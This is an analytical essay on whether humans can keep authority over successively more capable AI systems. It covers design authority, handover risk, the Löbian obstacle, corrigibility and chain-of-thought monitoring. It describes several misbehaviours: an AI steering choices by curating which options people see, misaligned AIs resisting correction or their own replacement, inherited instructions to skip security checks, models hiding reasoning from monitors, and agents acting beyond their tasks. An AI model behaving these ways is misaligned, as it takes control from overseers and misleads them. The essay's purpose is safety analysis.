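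If people ordered a new compression program, they could check it almost completely. The program must restore every compressed file exactly, and it must not crash or do anything else, such as send files to someone. A proof checker could confirm all of this even if no programmer could understand the design, and people could measure the speed and file sizes themselves.

People could check a new fertiliser, medicine or aircraft alloy only by testing it. Experts know most of what they want from such products, but some failures take years to appear, and no amount of computing power removes the wait. People can limit the damage by starting with a few fields or patients, provided they keep watching for failures and can withdraw the product.

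A plan to reform a country's economy would require much more trust. The country can try only one plan at a time, the results take years, and people disagree about what counts as success. A successor AI would require even more trust. The staff could prove things about the software that runs it and test its skills, but they would have to trust it to interpret orders that nobody has thought of yet.

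How people word an order affects how well they can check the result. They can ask for a program with a proof, or for a battery that uses a known chemistry, so that accelerated tests are informative. They can also ask for a new AI that differs only slightly from one they have used for months. But no wording would let a proof checker confirm that an AI will do what people mean.

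## The argument that people lose design authority when they stop understanding

A laboratory's staff can approve a successor even if nobody can prove that it will do what they mean. Critics ask what the approval would be worth if the staff didn't understand the design either. They doubt that people would keep design authority, which depends on their own grasp of a design. Their argument has four premises:

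1. People have real authority over a design only if they grasp it well enough to reject it for good reasons.
2. Past some point in an intelligence explosion, designs will rest on concepts that people lack.
3. People will then depend on AI to frame the options and explain them.
4. Whoever frames and explains the options in effect makes the decision.

If all four are true, approval becomes a formality. This could happen even if the AI never disobeyed an order and the staff kept all their legal rights.

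### From Wiener to Cotra

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener attacked the common belief that people can always step in and correct a machine they made. His example was a checkers program that learned from its own past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat its programmer, who no longer had a working understanding of how it reached its moves or what many of them were for.

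Wiener conceded that people could probably understand any machine they built, sooner or later, but he worried that they would understand it too late. Human criticism of a machine, he wrote, "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". The owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum output might go bankrupt with a stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Being able to switch the factory off is of little use to him if he can't tell when to do it. Wiener compared people in this position to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because they don't feel where their limbs are.

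He also thought that people wanted machines to be both intelligent and obedient, as slaveholders had wanted slaves to be, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He suggested that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have steered his master's actions, although the Roman gave all the orders.

Wiener's machines only had to be faster than people. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that machines could also differ from people in kind. He thought a dog's mind running at enormous speed would not reach human insight in a thousand years, and he expected a similarly deep gap between people and a strongly superhuman machine. In his view, such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Even in the kindest future he could imagine, people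 who stayed as they are might get only "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves".

Paul Christiano, who later worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, wrote in 2014 that people would find it increasingly hard to control events directly once machines did nearly all productive work, including management, investment and the design of new machines. AI Impacts quotes the passage in *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*. In his essay *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, Christiano calls the loss of human influence more speculative than his other two predictions, faster growth and lower wages, and he thought people were more likely to prevent it by coordinating. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, similarly assumes that AI systems will gain a lot of power and treats whether people would lose theirs as a further question.

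Ajeya Cotra's 2023 version is about an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult on his side. He must hire someone to run it until he grows up, and many people apply because the prize is so large. He can interview them, give them trial work and call their references, but none of this reliably separates the applicants who care about him from those who are good at pretending to. He owns the company throughout and can reject any applicant, but he has no good basis for deciding whom to reject.

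### Aguirre's case against control

In *Control Inversion*, Anthony Aguirre argues that people could not meaningfully control a superintelligence at all. He gives three reasons:

1. Control is adversarial. It would pit people against something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, whatever limits they began with.
2. Even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would differ so much from people in speed, complexity and depth of thought that control would be either impossible or meaningless.
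3. Companies and countries are racing each other, and there is economic pressure to delegate to AI, so people would undermine whatever controls they had.

Only the second reason would still apply if people had a cooperative AI and no rivals, because the first requires an AI whose aims conflict with people's and the third is about human incentives. Aguirre illustrates the second with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of her company. During one of her working days, her staff do ten weeks' work. If a question reaches her in the morning and she answers after lunch, they have spent about five weeks waiting or have gone ahead without her.

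Someone who doesn't understand all of a company's work can still set its policy, as the heads of large companies do now, if the staff share her aims and she has some way to notice when they stop. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, asks how people could control "something that we can neither understand nor predict". That is a good question when both are true, but people who could predict a system without understanding it would have at least some control over it.

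Aguirre also appeals to results from computer science. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) draws on one of the best known, Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. If a procedure could determine whether any given program would harm people, somebody could take a harmless program, add an instruction to do harm once it finishes, and check the new program. The new program would do harm only if the original one stops, so the check would also determine whether the original stops, and Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program. So no procedure can sort every possible program into harmful and harmless.

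A laboratory doesn't have to judge every possible program, though. It can refuse to run any program that lacks a proof of safety, and it can have its AI write programs in a way that makes them easier to prove safe. Aguirre thinks people might in theory control a superintelligence made of formally verified systems, if they built it with extreme care and expanded its abilities gradually, but he says that this would take a near-complete reversal of current priorities and practices. A proof also requires a formal specification, which people could perhaps write for a rule such as "never start a process without an authorised person's key" but not for "never mislead us".

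Aguirre proposes that until people know how to build more powerful systems safely, they should build tools that do not combine high autonomy, wide generality and superhuman intelligence.

### Clients who could not do the work

Laypeople often commission things they could never design, and nobody thinks hospital boards have lost control of medicine because they can't build a scanner. AI Impacts makes a similar point as the main counterargument to its own case: people don't generally seem to lose power by owning software that is far better than they are, even if it makes many decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people can control a system without manually approving every action. Limited permissions, automatic monitoring and rehearsed emergency procedures can provide much of that control, as long as people can still restrain the system when conditions change.

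The critics' best reply is that lay clients rely on other people who understand the design. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that depending on a human expert is acceptable because somebody in the community understands, and others can question that person, contradict them and hold them to account. A hospital board can hire a physicist to examine the scanner. The regulator employs engineers, and a manufacturer's engineer who lies to the regulator may lose their career. If no human understood a design, they would all have to ask an AI, and current AI systems have no career or reputation to lose. The developers do, but they wouldn't understand the design either.

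*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* also reports the philosopher Ortmann's opposing view that people need only establish that an AI is reliable before relying on it. The history of medicine supports this up to a point. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anybody worked out how it relieves pain, but they could still see what the drug did, learn its side effects and stop giving it to patients it harmed.

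So the first premise is too strong. People can reject a design for good reasons without understanding it, if they have evidence that doesn't come from whoever made it. Doctors got such evidence about aspirin from millions of patients over decades, but a laboratory deciding whether to run a new successor would have nothing comparable.

### Explanations people could follow

Designs might never exceed what human concepts can describe. Rost distinguishes opaque systems, whose reasoning people can't see, from incomprehensible ones, whose reasoning people couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether offenders will commit new crimes, is opaque because its developer claimed trade secrecy, but it is a simple statistical model that any statistician could understand. Better research tools might let people see the reasoning of neural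 networks too, but they wouldn't help people follow reasoning that is incomprehensible.

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) gives a reason to expect understandable designs. If an AI organises what it learns into modules and levels, each simple enough to inspect, people could understand the whole one level at a time. People already understand computers this way, with one engineer knowing the transistors, another the processor and a third the operating system. Whether people supervise an AI's self-improvement would then depend mostly on what they choose. The 3SUM algorithm is also evidence that explanation is possible, since two experts turned a machine's discovery into something others could follow and extend.

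But an explanation can convince people without making them better informed. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) cites experiments in which people often accepted incorrect AI recommendations, and explanations did not reliably correct this. A good way to test whether an explanation has given people authority over a design, and not just confidence in it, is to plant an error in the design and see whether they can find it.

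*Human-controllable AI* (2025) warns that an AI that keeps changing itself could outpace managers who review it once a day. It also describes a paradox in which each control mechanism people add makes the system more complex, and so harder to control. Laboratories could demand modular designs and clear explanations, but would give up some speed and performance.

No one knows how much people would give up by insisting on understanding AI designs. Rost argues that an AI whose advantage comes from thinking in ways people can't would lose that advantage if it had to reason only in terms they can follow. That is true almost by definition, but much of an AI's advantage might come from speed, memory and patience, which wouldn't prevent people from understanding the results afterwards. The evidence so far, mostly from mathematics and software, does not show that AI designs depend on concepts people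 can't understand, though later designs may. Wiener's bottle factory suggests that people could lose control well before then by understanding each design too late.

### Advisers who compete

People who can't judge a design might rely on rival AIs, like the critics Drexler proposes, to expose a misleading description. This works well when the rival's claim is easy to check. Cotra's boy can't evaluate a business strategy, but if one applicant tells him that another has a conviction for fraud, he can ask the court. A rival AI might turn a dispute about an unfamiliar battery chemistry into a prediction that the cell will catch fire at 60 °C, which anyone with an oven can test.

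It works less well when every accusation leads to another argument that the judge can't follow. If two applicants accuse each other of ruinous plans, the boy knows little more than he did before, and he may hire the better talker. Engels and colleagues' debates are a crude example of this problem, since weak judges did little better than chance against much stronger AIs.

If the boy had one competent adult he could trust, that adult could help him choose the others. Christiano's proposal of iterated amplification, which he describes in 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, is meant to provide such an ally. A person first trains an AI weaker than they are. Once it is useful, several copies of it help the person oversee the training of a better one, and the process repeats. The aim is for the person and the assistants together to always know more than the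 AI in training. However, if an early assistant is unreliable, its faults can affect every later round. Christiano says that by the end, the person's own role becomes "kind of minimal".

Some of the advisers could be human. The economist Patrick Francois, in *Comment*, expects that managing the relationship between human decision-makers and their machines will involve people at many levels, however productive the machines become. Such a large staff could give a laboratory's leaders advice that doesn't come from the AI, but only if its members investigated designs themselves, because people who just pass on an AI's summary add nothing to it.

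### Refusing whatever is not explained

People could also make it a rule to approve only designs they understand. The AI would then have to explain its designs to get them approved.

A simple example shows how much power this right gives. Suppose an AI could offer a client any of 100 designs, and its preferences among them are unrelated to hers. It shows her three, and she must pick one. The AI can get its favourite chosen by showing it with two designs she likes less, unless its favourite is one of the two she likes least. So the AI gets its favourite 98% of the time, even though she chooses freely among the three designs she sees.

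Suppose she can also refuse all three designs and keep what she has, and that she would consider 50 of the 100 designs an improvement. If she can tell which 50 they are, the AI can no longer make her worse off. But it can still show her whichever of the 50 it prefers, again alongside two she likes less. Unless she is willing to hold out for something better, her veto only ensures that she ends up no worse off, and the AI chooses which improvement she gets. A rival AI that was free to add a fourth design would greatly weaken this power.

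The rule also has a drawback. In his interview, Christiano imagines an AI that wants to build a particle accelerator in a certain way and justifies it with a physics argument that people can't follow. They can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse because they don't understand it, which permanently closes off a large part of what the AI could do for them. Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to work would produce a clearly inferior machine, so competition would favour more dangerous ones. This is a reason to drop the rule, but it doesn't show that people must. Christiano says that people who could safely ignore their competitors could take things slowly and try to understand.

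People could also lose the power of refusal less noticeably, by no longer wanting it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) observes that an operator can remain responsible for the final decision while the system shapes what the operator notices and how confident they feel. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), which is about how people respond when a chatbot displays its reasoning, discusses a philosophical account on which a trusted authority's word replaces a person's own weighing of the evidence instead of adding to it. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre describes a chief executive whose AI repeatedly gives good advice, and asks when her role will shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead". The habit of approving would be hard for someone in her position to resist because trusting the advice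 would be right on most days.

### Six tests of authority

In ordinary life, people who can't follow an expert's reasoning can often fall back on institutions. Rost's 2026 study asks how well these would hold up if a superintelligence had an official role in government. The conditions are generous. The AI tries to do its job, a constitution limits it to one area, people can override or dismiss it, and its mandate regularly comes up for renewal. Rost applies six tests to this arrangement, and it fails four of them for reasons that come from the gap in ability and not from any detail of the design:

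| Test | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Can the wider system survive if it breaks down? | Fails, but several AIs that check one another might help |
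| Accountability | Must it explain itself and face consequences? | Depends mainly on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends mainly on technical progress |

The subsidiarity failure is the easiest to imagine happening in a laboratory. An AI does one job very well, so people reasonably give it the next one. The boundaries between jobs are already vague, and during a crisis the AI does something outside its mandate, which people approve afterwards because it worked. The human share of the work shrinks even though each step is properly authorised.

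A central bank faces the kind of independent checks that Rost expects to fail together. It may be secretive, but legislators can question its governor, see whether prices are rising and appoint somebody else. Even judging a superintelligence by its results would be harder, because it could anticipate and influence the measures people use, and it might change the world so much that nobody could say how things would have gone without it.

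Rost considers the objection that the study assumes its own conclusion. The tests come from democratic theory, in which citizens are expected to understand their rulers, so an AI that by definition exceeds their understanding was bound to fail. Rost answers that the same tests give mixed results for courts, central banks and the European Union, and that the AI's failures reveal an assumption political theorists have never had to state. This is a fair defence of the tests in general, but the legitimacy failure still follows almost directly from how Rost defines the case. It shows what people would lose if the gap in understanding became that wide, but doesn't show whether it will. Rost's AI also holds public authority, while a laboratory's AI only makes proposals, so the findings apply to the laboratory to the extent that making the proposals amounts to making the decisions.

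### The premise that carries the most weight

The argument depends most on the claim that people would rely on AI for both the options and the explanations. That could happen because the designs are beyond human concepts, or because people understand them too slowly, as in Wiener's delays. The argument could therefore succeed even if people could eventually understand everything. It fails wherever people have an independent source of reasons to say no. Lay clients can consult human experts, and doctors had such a source in their patients. People who order a battery could test it on a bench, even if nobody understood the chemistry. People who order a successor would have the least independent evidence, because its most important qualities are the hardest to test.

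### Instructions from ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes a difficulty in asking an AI for something, separate from the difficulty of judging what it delivers. He assumes that the AI tries to follow instructions and that engineers can align it however they choose. A superintelligence would still have options that people had never imagined, and human concepts would fit those options badly.

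No person can give an example of an option that no person could think of, so Conitzer uses an analogy. Suppose that ants had somehow managed to align humans with their interests, where success means that the humans do what ants want by the ants' own concepts. He imagines seven memoirs by such humans, each under a different arrangement:

1. The humans do only jobs that ants understand. They build bridges and spear anteaters. When a disease strikes, nobody has studied disease, and the colonies collapse.
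2. The humans can do as they like and get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies in order to kill them. The ants could not grasp the idea of an anteater farm even if somebody tried to explain it.
3. The humans can study in their spare time, but what they do for the ants stays the same. They identify the fungus that is killing the ants, and the colonies die anyway.
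4. The humans can only give information. They manage to tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infection.
5. The humans can act on their own theories, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony. An antifungal treatment is off limits, and many colonies collapse.
6. The humans can do anything except alter what is sacred to ants, such as the ant hill. They fill other planets with laboratories devoted to protecting the ants, who stay on Earth and never learn what a planet is. If the ants might have liked to live elsewhere in slightly different hills, the rule forbids it.
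7. The humans try to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A council decides, after some controversy, that certain ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light.

Several of these correspond to real proposals. The fourth is an AI that only answers questions, and the seventh is an AI that learns what people want by observing them. Tight rules prevent the humans from giving most of the help they could, but loosening the rules leaves the important decisions to the humans.

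The analogy is weakest where it relies on ants being unable to approve a result without understanding the method, because people can easily do so. A parent in 1700 knew nothing about viruses but could have asked for something to stop children dying of smallpox and seen whether it worked. Someone following that parent's orders would have been free to use a treatment the parent didn't understand, the equivalent of the antifungal. An AI trained on human writing also starts with human concepts, whereas the humans in Conitzer's analogy did not get theirs from ants. A long line of successor AIs might still move away from human concepts.

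Conitzer considers whether the gap between superintelligence and people might be smaller than the gap between people and ants. Perhaps superintelligence would understand each subject only as well as a gifted person could after a lifetime of study, so that people could still contribute usefully to decisions. He doubts it. Humans appeared very recently, so there is little reason to think they are near the limit of possible intelligence, and physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. But physicists have used quantum mechanics to design lasers and computer chips, so people can evidently have authority over designs that rest on ideas they find deeply strange.

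The analogy is much stronger for questions about what people would want. Suppose an AI offered to prevent death by making a perfect copy of each person before they died. Many people could understand the offer, and even watch it work, and still not know whether they wanted it, because people disagree about whether the copy would be the same person. The AI could predict what they would say after years of reflection, but their answer might depend on how it guided that reflection. Conitzer thinks much depends on whether there are facts about right and wrong. A superintelligence might discover such facts if they exist, but otherwise it has little to guide it where people's own wishes don't settle the question.

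He suspects that many alignment researchers have a more modest AI in mind. One of his examples is an AI that is not superintelligent but can build one that is. People might ask it to help them align its successor, and he thinks it could help somewhat. But it would probably know as little as they do about how things look to a superintelligence.

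## Whether an AI that follows orders builds a successor that does

People who own an AI like Conitzer's, which follows instructions and can build a much more capable successor, will want to ask it to build one. No other request is as hard to take back. A laboratory that gets a bad battery can ask the same AI for another, but once it puts a bad successor to work, all its later requests go to that successor, including the request to fix the problem.

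To stay in control, people therefore need the first AI and every successor to take direction for as long as the explosion lasts. An AI could follow every instruction itself and still build a successor that doesn't.

### Twenty handovers

Suppose each handover from one AI to the next has a 99% chance of producing a successor that takes direction as willingly as the AI that built it. If failures are independent and permanent, the chance that twenty handovers all succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If each handover has a 95% chance of success, that falls to about 36%. A laboratory that wanted a 90% chance of all twenty succeeding would need each one to succeed about 99.5% of the time. Twenty handovers would take five years at one every three months, or six months at one every nine days.

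Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the other assumptions matter just as much. The table assumes a 5% risk at the first handover and varies what happens after that.

| Assumption | Chance that the AI still takes direction after twenty handovers |
|---|---|
| The risk grows by a tenth at each handover | 4% |
| The risk stays at 5% | 36% |
| The risk shrinks by a tenth at each handover | 64% |
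| The risk stays at 5%, but the staff repair four faults in five before the new AI starts work | 82% |
| The risk halves at each handover | 90% |
| All failures have one cause, so the method either fails at the first handover or always works | 95% |

If each generation were much better at alignment than the last, nearly all the danger would come in the first few handovers. If the risk halved each time, the chance that every handover succeeds would stay near 90%, however many handovers followed. The 95% in the last row is less reassuring than it looks, because a training method might work on every AI too weak to deceive its testers and fail on the first one that can deceive them. Early successes would therefore be poor evidence about later handovers.

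People may also be able to repair a faulty AI later. Suppose the risk stays at 5%, but people have an even chance of repairing a faulty AI at each later handover. After twenty handovers, the chance that the AI takes direction is 91%, although people would probably have had a faulty AI at some point. If the chance of repair is only one in ten, the figure is 68%. But people can repair a faulty AI only if it lets them. Lermen warns that a sufficiently capable misaligned AI could resist correction and prevent its own replacement. The chance of repair would then be zero, and the chance that the AI takes direction would again be 36%. A fault that makes an AI refuse correction is therefore much more dangerous than one that makes it bad at designing batteries.

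### What successors inherit

Small experiments already show faults passing from one version of an AI system to the next. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Roesner and Kohno. They used a system in which one agent rewrites its own improvement procedure and a second agent that does the tasks. Some tampered practice tasks led the system to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks. They kept doing so after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks, presumably because nothing in those tasks exposed the fault.

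A person could have found that instruction by reading and deleted it. A fault that training has spread through billions of numerical weights would be much harder to find. Pu and colleagues report little evidence so far of successful repair across successors, and say that studies of systems that revise their own improvement procedures have focused on gains in capability.

Tests on one AI may also reveal little about its descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a mismatch between a coding agent's score and how much its later versions improve. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that a successor can inherit greater skill at tasks without a better way of improving itself. If this is true of coding, which is easy to score, a laboratory can't assume that the descendants of an AI that follows orders will follow them too.

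*SAHOO* (2026) presents an index meant to measure the drift directly. It tracks changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical pattern of a system's output over cycles of self-improvement. On three kinds of benchmark task, quality improved while alignment stayed stable by this measure. An index like this could reveal drift that shows up in everyday work, but it would probably miss an AI that wrote as it always had but would act differently in a situation the benchmarks didn't include.

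### Trusting a stronger reasoner

An AI that designs its own successor has the same difficulty as the laboratory's staff, since it must approve something more capable than itself. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an idealised version of this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A property tiles if an agent that has it will build only successors that also have it. They looked for mathematical proof because an AI might rewrite itself a huge number of times. If each change has a one-in-a-million risk of failure, the chance of making a million changes without a failure is only 37%.

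Consider an agent that acts only when it can prove that the action achieves its goal. It is thinking of building a successor that follows the same rule. It can't predict each of the successor's actions, because an agent that could do that would already be as clever as the successor. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, discuss this problem under the name Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge. The agent needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true, and this is where the difficulty comes in:

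1. Let T be the axioms and rules that both agents reason with. To approve the successor, the first agent must prove in T that "if T proves P, then P is true", whatever claim P the successor might act on.
2. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, shows that T can prove this sentence about P only if T can already prove P itself.
3. If T could prove the sentence for every claim, it could therefore prove every claim, including 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

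The agent can still approve a successor that reasons from weaker axioms, because it can often prove from its own axioms that weaker ones are sound. But each generation would have weaker axioms than the one before, so the chain of successors would eventually end.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless chain in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set strength. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) calls these constructions clever but nonstandard, and considers letting the second agent think but not act. Too much trust in a successor also causes problems. In the procrastination paradox, which Demski and Garrabrant also discuss, an agent that must press a button at some point reasons that its successor will press it. Every successor reasons the same way, so no agent ever presses it.

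*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that can reason about their own reasoning, and offers two that stay consistent. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski restates the problem as "when can one intelligence trust another?" His current project is much closer to the question a laboratory faces. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, he represents human scientific progress and AI progress as two idealised learners to study when one should trust the other.

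Löb's theorem shows that trust is a problem even when an AI and its successor have exactly the same goal. If an AI vouched for its successor, at least part of its case would have to rest on something weaker than proof, such as tests or a track record. This won't stop anyone from building a successor, because neither laboratories nor today's AI models wait for proof before they act.

### A ravine or a balance beam

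Proof might not be necessary if small errors corrected themselves. Paul Christiano argued in *Corrigibility* (2017) that they would, as long as the AI is corrigible. He uses the word broadly to mean that the AI helps people find and fix the mistakes they made in building it, keeps them informed and leaves them in control.

Christiano says most agents would prefer successors that share their own preferences. If an AI's preferences were a slightly distorted version of what people want, its successor would inherit the distortion and might add to it. A corrigible AI instead prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. It may know these only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would want the next AI to know them better.

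How each AI handles the errors it inherits makes a large difference after many handovers. Suppose each handover introduces one unit of new error. If each AI passes on all the error it inherited, there are 20 units after twenty handovers. If each AI first increases the inherited error by a tenth, there are about 57. If each AI corrects half of what it inherited, the total never reaches 2. Christiano compares a self-correcting line of AIs to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, while the usual picture is of someone on a balance beam who could fall at any step. He calls the region in which errors shrink a broad basin of attraction, so developers only need to get close enough to end up inside it.

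Christiano thinks this is feasible because an AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values to predict that people dislike being misled or want the off switch to work. Smarter AIs should predict this better, but predicting what people would object to doesn't make an AI avoid doing it. His proposal relies on training an AI to act on what its overseer wants in the short term. He warns that an AI that accepted correction only because this served its long-term goals could become people's adversary if those goals differed even slightly from theirs. He also admits that learned corrigibility doesn't protect against failures of the learning itself.

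Yudkowsky worries that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then reconsider corrigibility once it is more intelligent and reach extreme conclusions. Christiano replies that corrigibility would be part of how the AI reasons, rather than a principle it examines. Neither could test this on an AI far beyond human ability. *The limits of corrigibility* adds that strong corrigibility requires working out what humans value, and that this matters more as an AI's decisions become more powerful and longer-lasting. For instance, any way of presenting a hard choice to people will influence them, so an AI that wants to avoid manipulating them has to know which influences they would accept.

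Jeremy Gillen makes an engineering objection in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He compares the problem to building a cargo ship that has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, when the builder can test it only on a lake. Leaks and drag show up on the lake and are easy to fix. After that, more lake tests don't help, and the builder needs a theory of waves, rust and human error. For an AI, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has run ten large research projects and redesigned itself along the way, and developers have no comparable theory. They can train away a bad behaviour they have seen, but they don't know whether they removed its cause or taught the AI to pass the test. A corrigible AI would help them look for faults, but it would also be guessing about how it was going to change.

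A commenter asked why the AI couldn't notice and report a fault as it began to appear. Gillen accepts that it could if the change were gradual, but thinks many changes would be too quick or too messy to catch. The discussion also compares the process to people losing their religion, often over years and through one narrow doubt after another. Gillen considers this a decent analogy, with the developers in the role of the pastor, who sometimes reverses the loss of faith.

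Gillen believes this path to corrigible AI is almost certain to fail. He bases this on imagining faults that would pass every available test and judging how likely each one was, and he concedes that this method could exaggerate the risk. His objection to Christiano's argument is strongest where successors differ greatly from their predecessors. If the steps were small, faults would build up slowly and the developers might learn from them, unless the AI had already become good enough to pass their tests on purpose.

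### What developers can see

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki, who works at a leading laboratory, describes a similar gap between testing and use. He thinks value alignment is what matters in the long term, because future AIs will work in situations less and less like their training and must keep to human values whether or not they believe anyone is watching. He therefore sees the fundamental challenge as generalisation, which is how a model applies what it learned to new cases. "We do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization", he writes, and he thinks researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. They would then be relying on that AI before they had the theory they wanted for trusting it, much as Good relied on the first machine to explain how to control it.

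Pachocki describes two main ways to train for alignment. Developers can reward a model for behaviour that fits a written set of rules or principles, which works well on average but depends on how many situations the training covers. They can instead build on the good character that a model can pick up from its training data, but hard training towards difficult goals can teach the model to use good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted outside the tasks people had given them.

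Without a theory, developers have to watch what models do. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The company rewards the results and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable for several reasons:

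- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line they wanted to keep.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models can do more without writing any reasoning down.

This loss would matter greatly when an AI was designing its successor, because its written reasoning might be the only readable record of why it chose one training method over another. Pachocki hopes to restore some of the value of reading that reasoning, partly by combining it with tools that directly monitor a model's internal activity.

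He also says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is "significantly better aligned" than its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (2026), a commentary, replies that this may be true in some ways and not in others, and asks for a more precise claim, such as half as much misaligned behaviour in typical tasks. It also calls Astra's lack of monitorability alarming. If both are right, the newer model behaves better, but people are less able to check whether the improvement extends beyond its behaviour.

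### Whether alignment research could keep up

The risk at each handover would shrink if alignment research advanced faster than capability, and it would probably grow if alignment fell behind. Lermen expects alignment to fall behind, because automation speeds up research most where people can score the results. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Some parts of alignment research have benchmarks too, including one for methods of interpreting small models, but most do not. If automation made capability research ten times faster and alignment research three times faster, one year would produce ten years' worth of capability progress at the old pace and three years' worth of alignment progress.

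Lermen points out that this would also undermine oversight, because reliable AI overseers are one of the things alignment research is supposed to produce.

The reply is that AI can do alignment research as well. In 2023, OpenAI announced a plan to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then give it vast computing power. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, AI agents outperformed two human researchers on a real alignment problem, though people supplied the scoring. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* uses the phrase "AI for AI safety" for the general approach of using AI to get better at making the next generation safe. The AIs that help don't need to be safe at every level of ability, only safe enough to help with the next step.

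Pachocki adds that advances in alignment have usually come with general progress. Training on human feedback was essential to the first AI assistants, and reading a model's chain of thought became possible only once reasoning models existed. Both are good examples, but the second also supports Lermen, because developers are now losing some of their ability to monitor AI this way as reasoning models improve.

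*An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* raises another difficulty, that an AI able to do alignment research looks very much like an AI able to improve itself. A laboratory with such an AI could still decide how to divide its work between alignment and capability. If an hour of AI labour achieved only a third as much in alignment as in capability, the laboratory could assign three times as many hours to alignment. That might close the gap in Lermen's argument, but the laboratory's products would improve more slowly, and it would still need a way to tell whether the extra hours had accomplished anything.

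### The last alignment work people do

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, calls fully automated alignment research a contradiction in terms. If people build an AI to do all the remaining alignment work, building that AI is the last alignment work they do. From then on, the whole system is either aligned with humanity or it isn't. He allows for a possible exception if the AI could consult faithful simulations of people, which is not feasible at present.

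This argument is correct about a process that people start and then leave, but it doesn't show that such a process would fail. If Christiano is right, the first AI only has to be close enough to corrigible that its successors become more corrigible. The argument also doesn't apply to a laboratory whose staff can still reject a successor. Conitzer doubts that they would. He suggests that experienced judges already tend to defer to a simple program that labels a defendant high-risk, and the laboratory's staff would have to contradict a superhuman AI's argument about an even more capable AI.

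How long people could keep finding faults would depend on what the explosion produced. Conitzer describes three levels it might reach: a much stronger version of today's AI that still acts mainly through computers, AI that runs factories and robots but thinks in terms people can follow, or AI that understands the world through concepts people don't have. At the third level, consulting people about the AI's plans would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or to Turkey, and people could contribute almost nothing to a repair. Conitzer doesn't know how anyone could show that the explosion would stop before that level, and he suspects that few people have thought much about the question.

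He does think some automated alignment process would be better than none if people start an explosion anyway, though he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary" approach. His more concrete evidence is that leading AI models have failed in several new ways in the past two years, and he isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated them. One example is reasoning models whose own reasoning leads them to act against their safety training. Surprises like these are a reason to distrust any precise figure for the risk per handover, because people can estimate the risk only from the kinds of failure they have thought of.

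## Whether people would keep the decisions, who they would be, and what they would order

Even if a laboratory's staff can tell a good successor AI from a bad one, they might stop checking, because checking takes time and a rival that skips it gets ahead. Figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 give some idea of how much work people had already handed over to AI.

### What laboratories delegated in 2026

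When Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, AI wrote only a few per cent of the code the company added to its codebase. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of it. The figure for September was over 90%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

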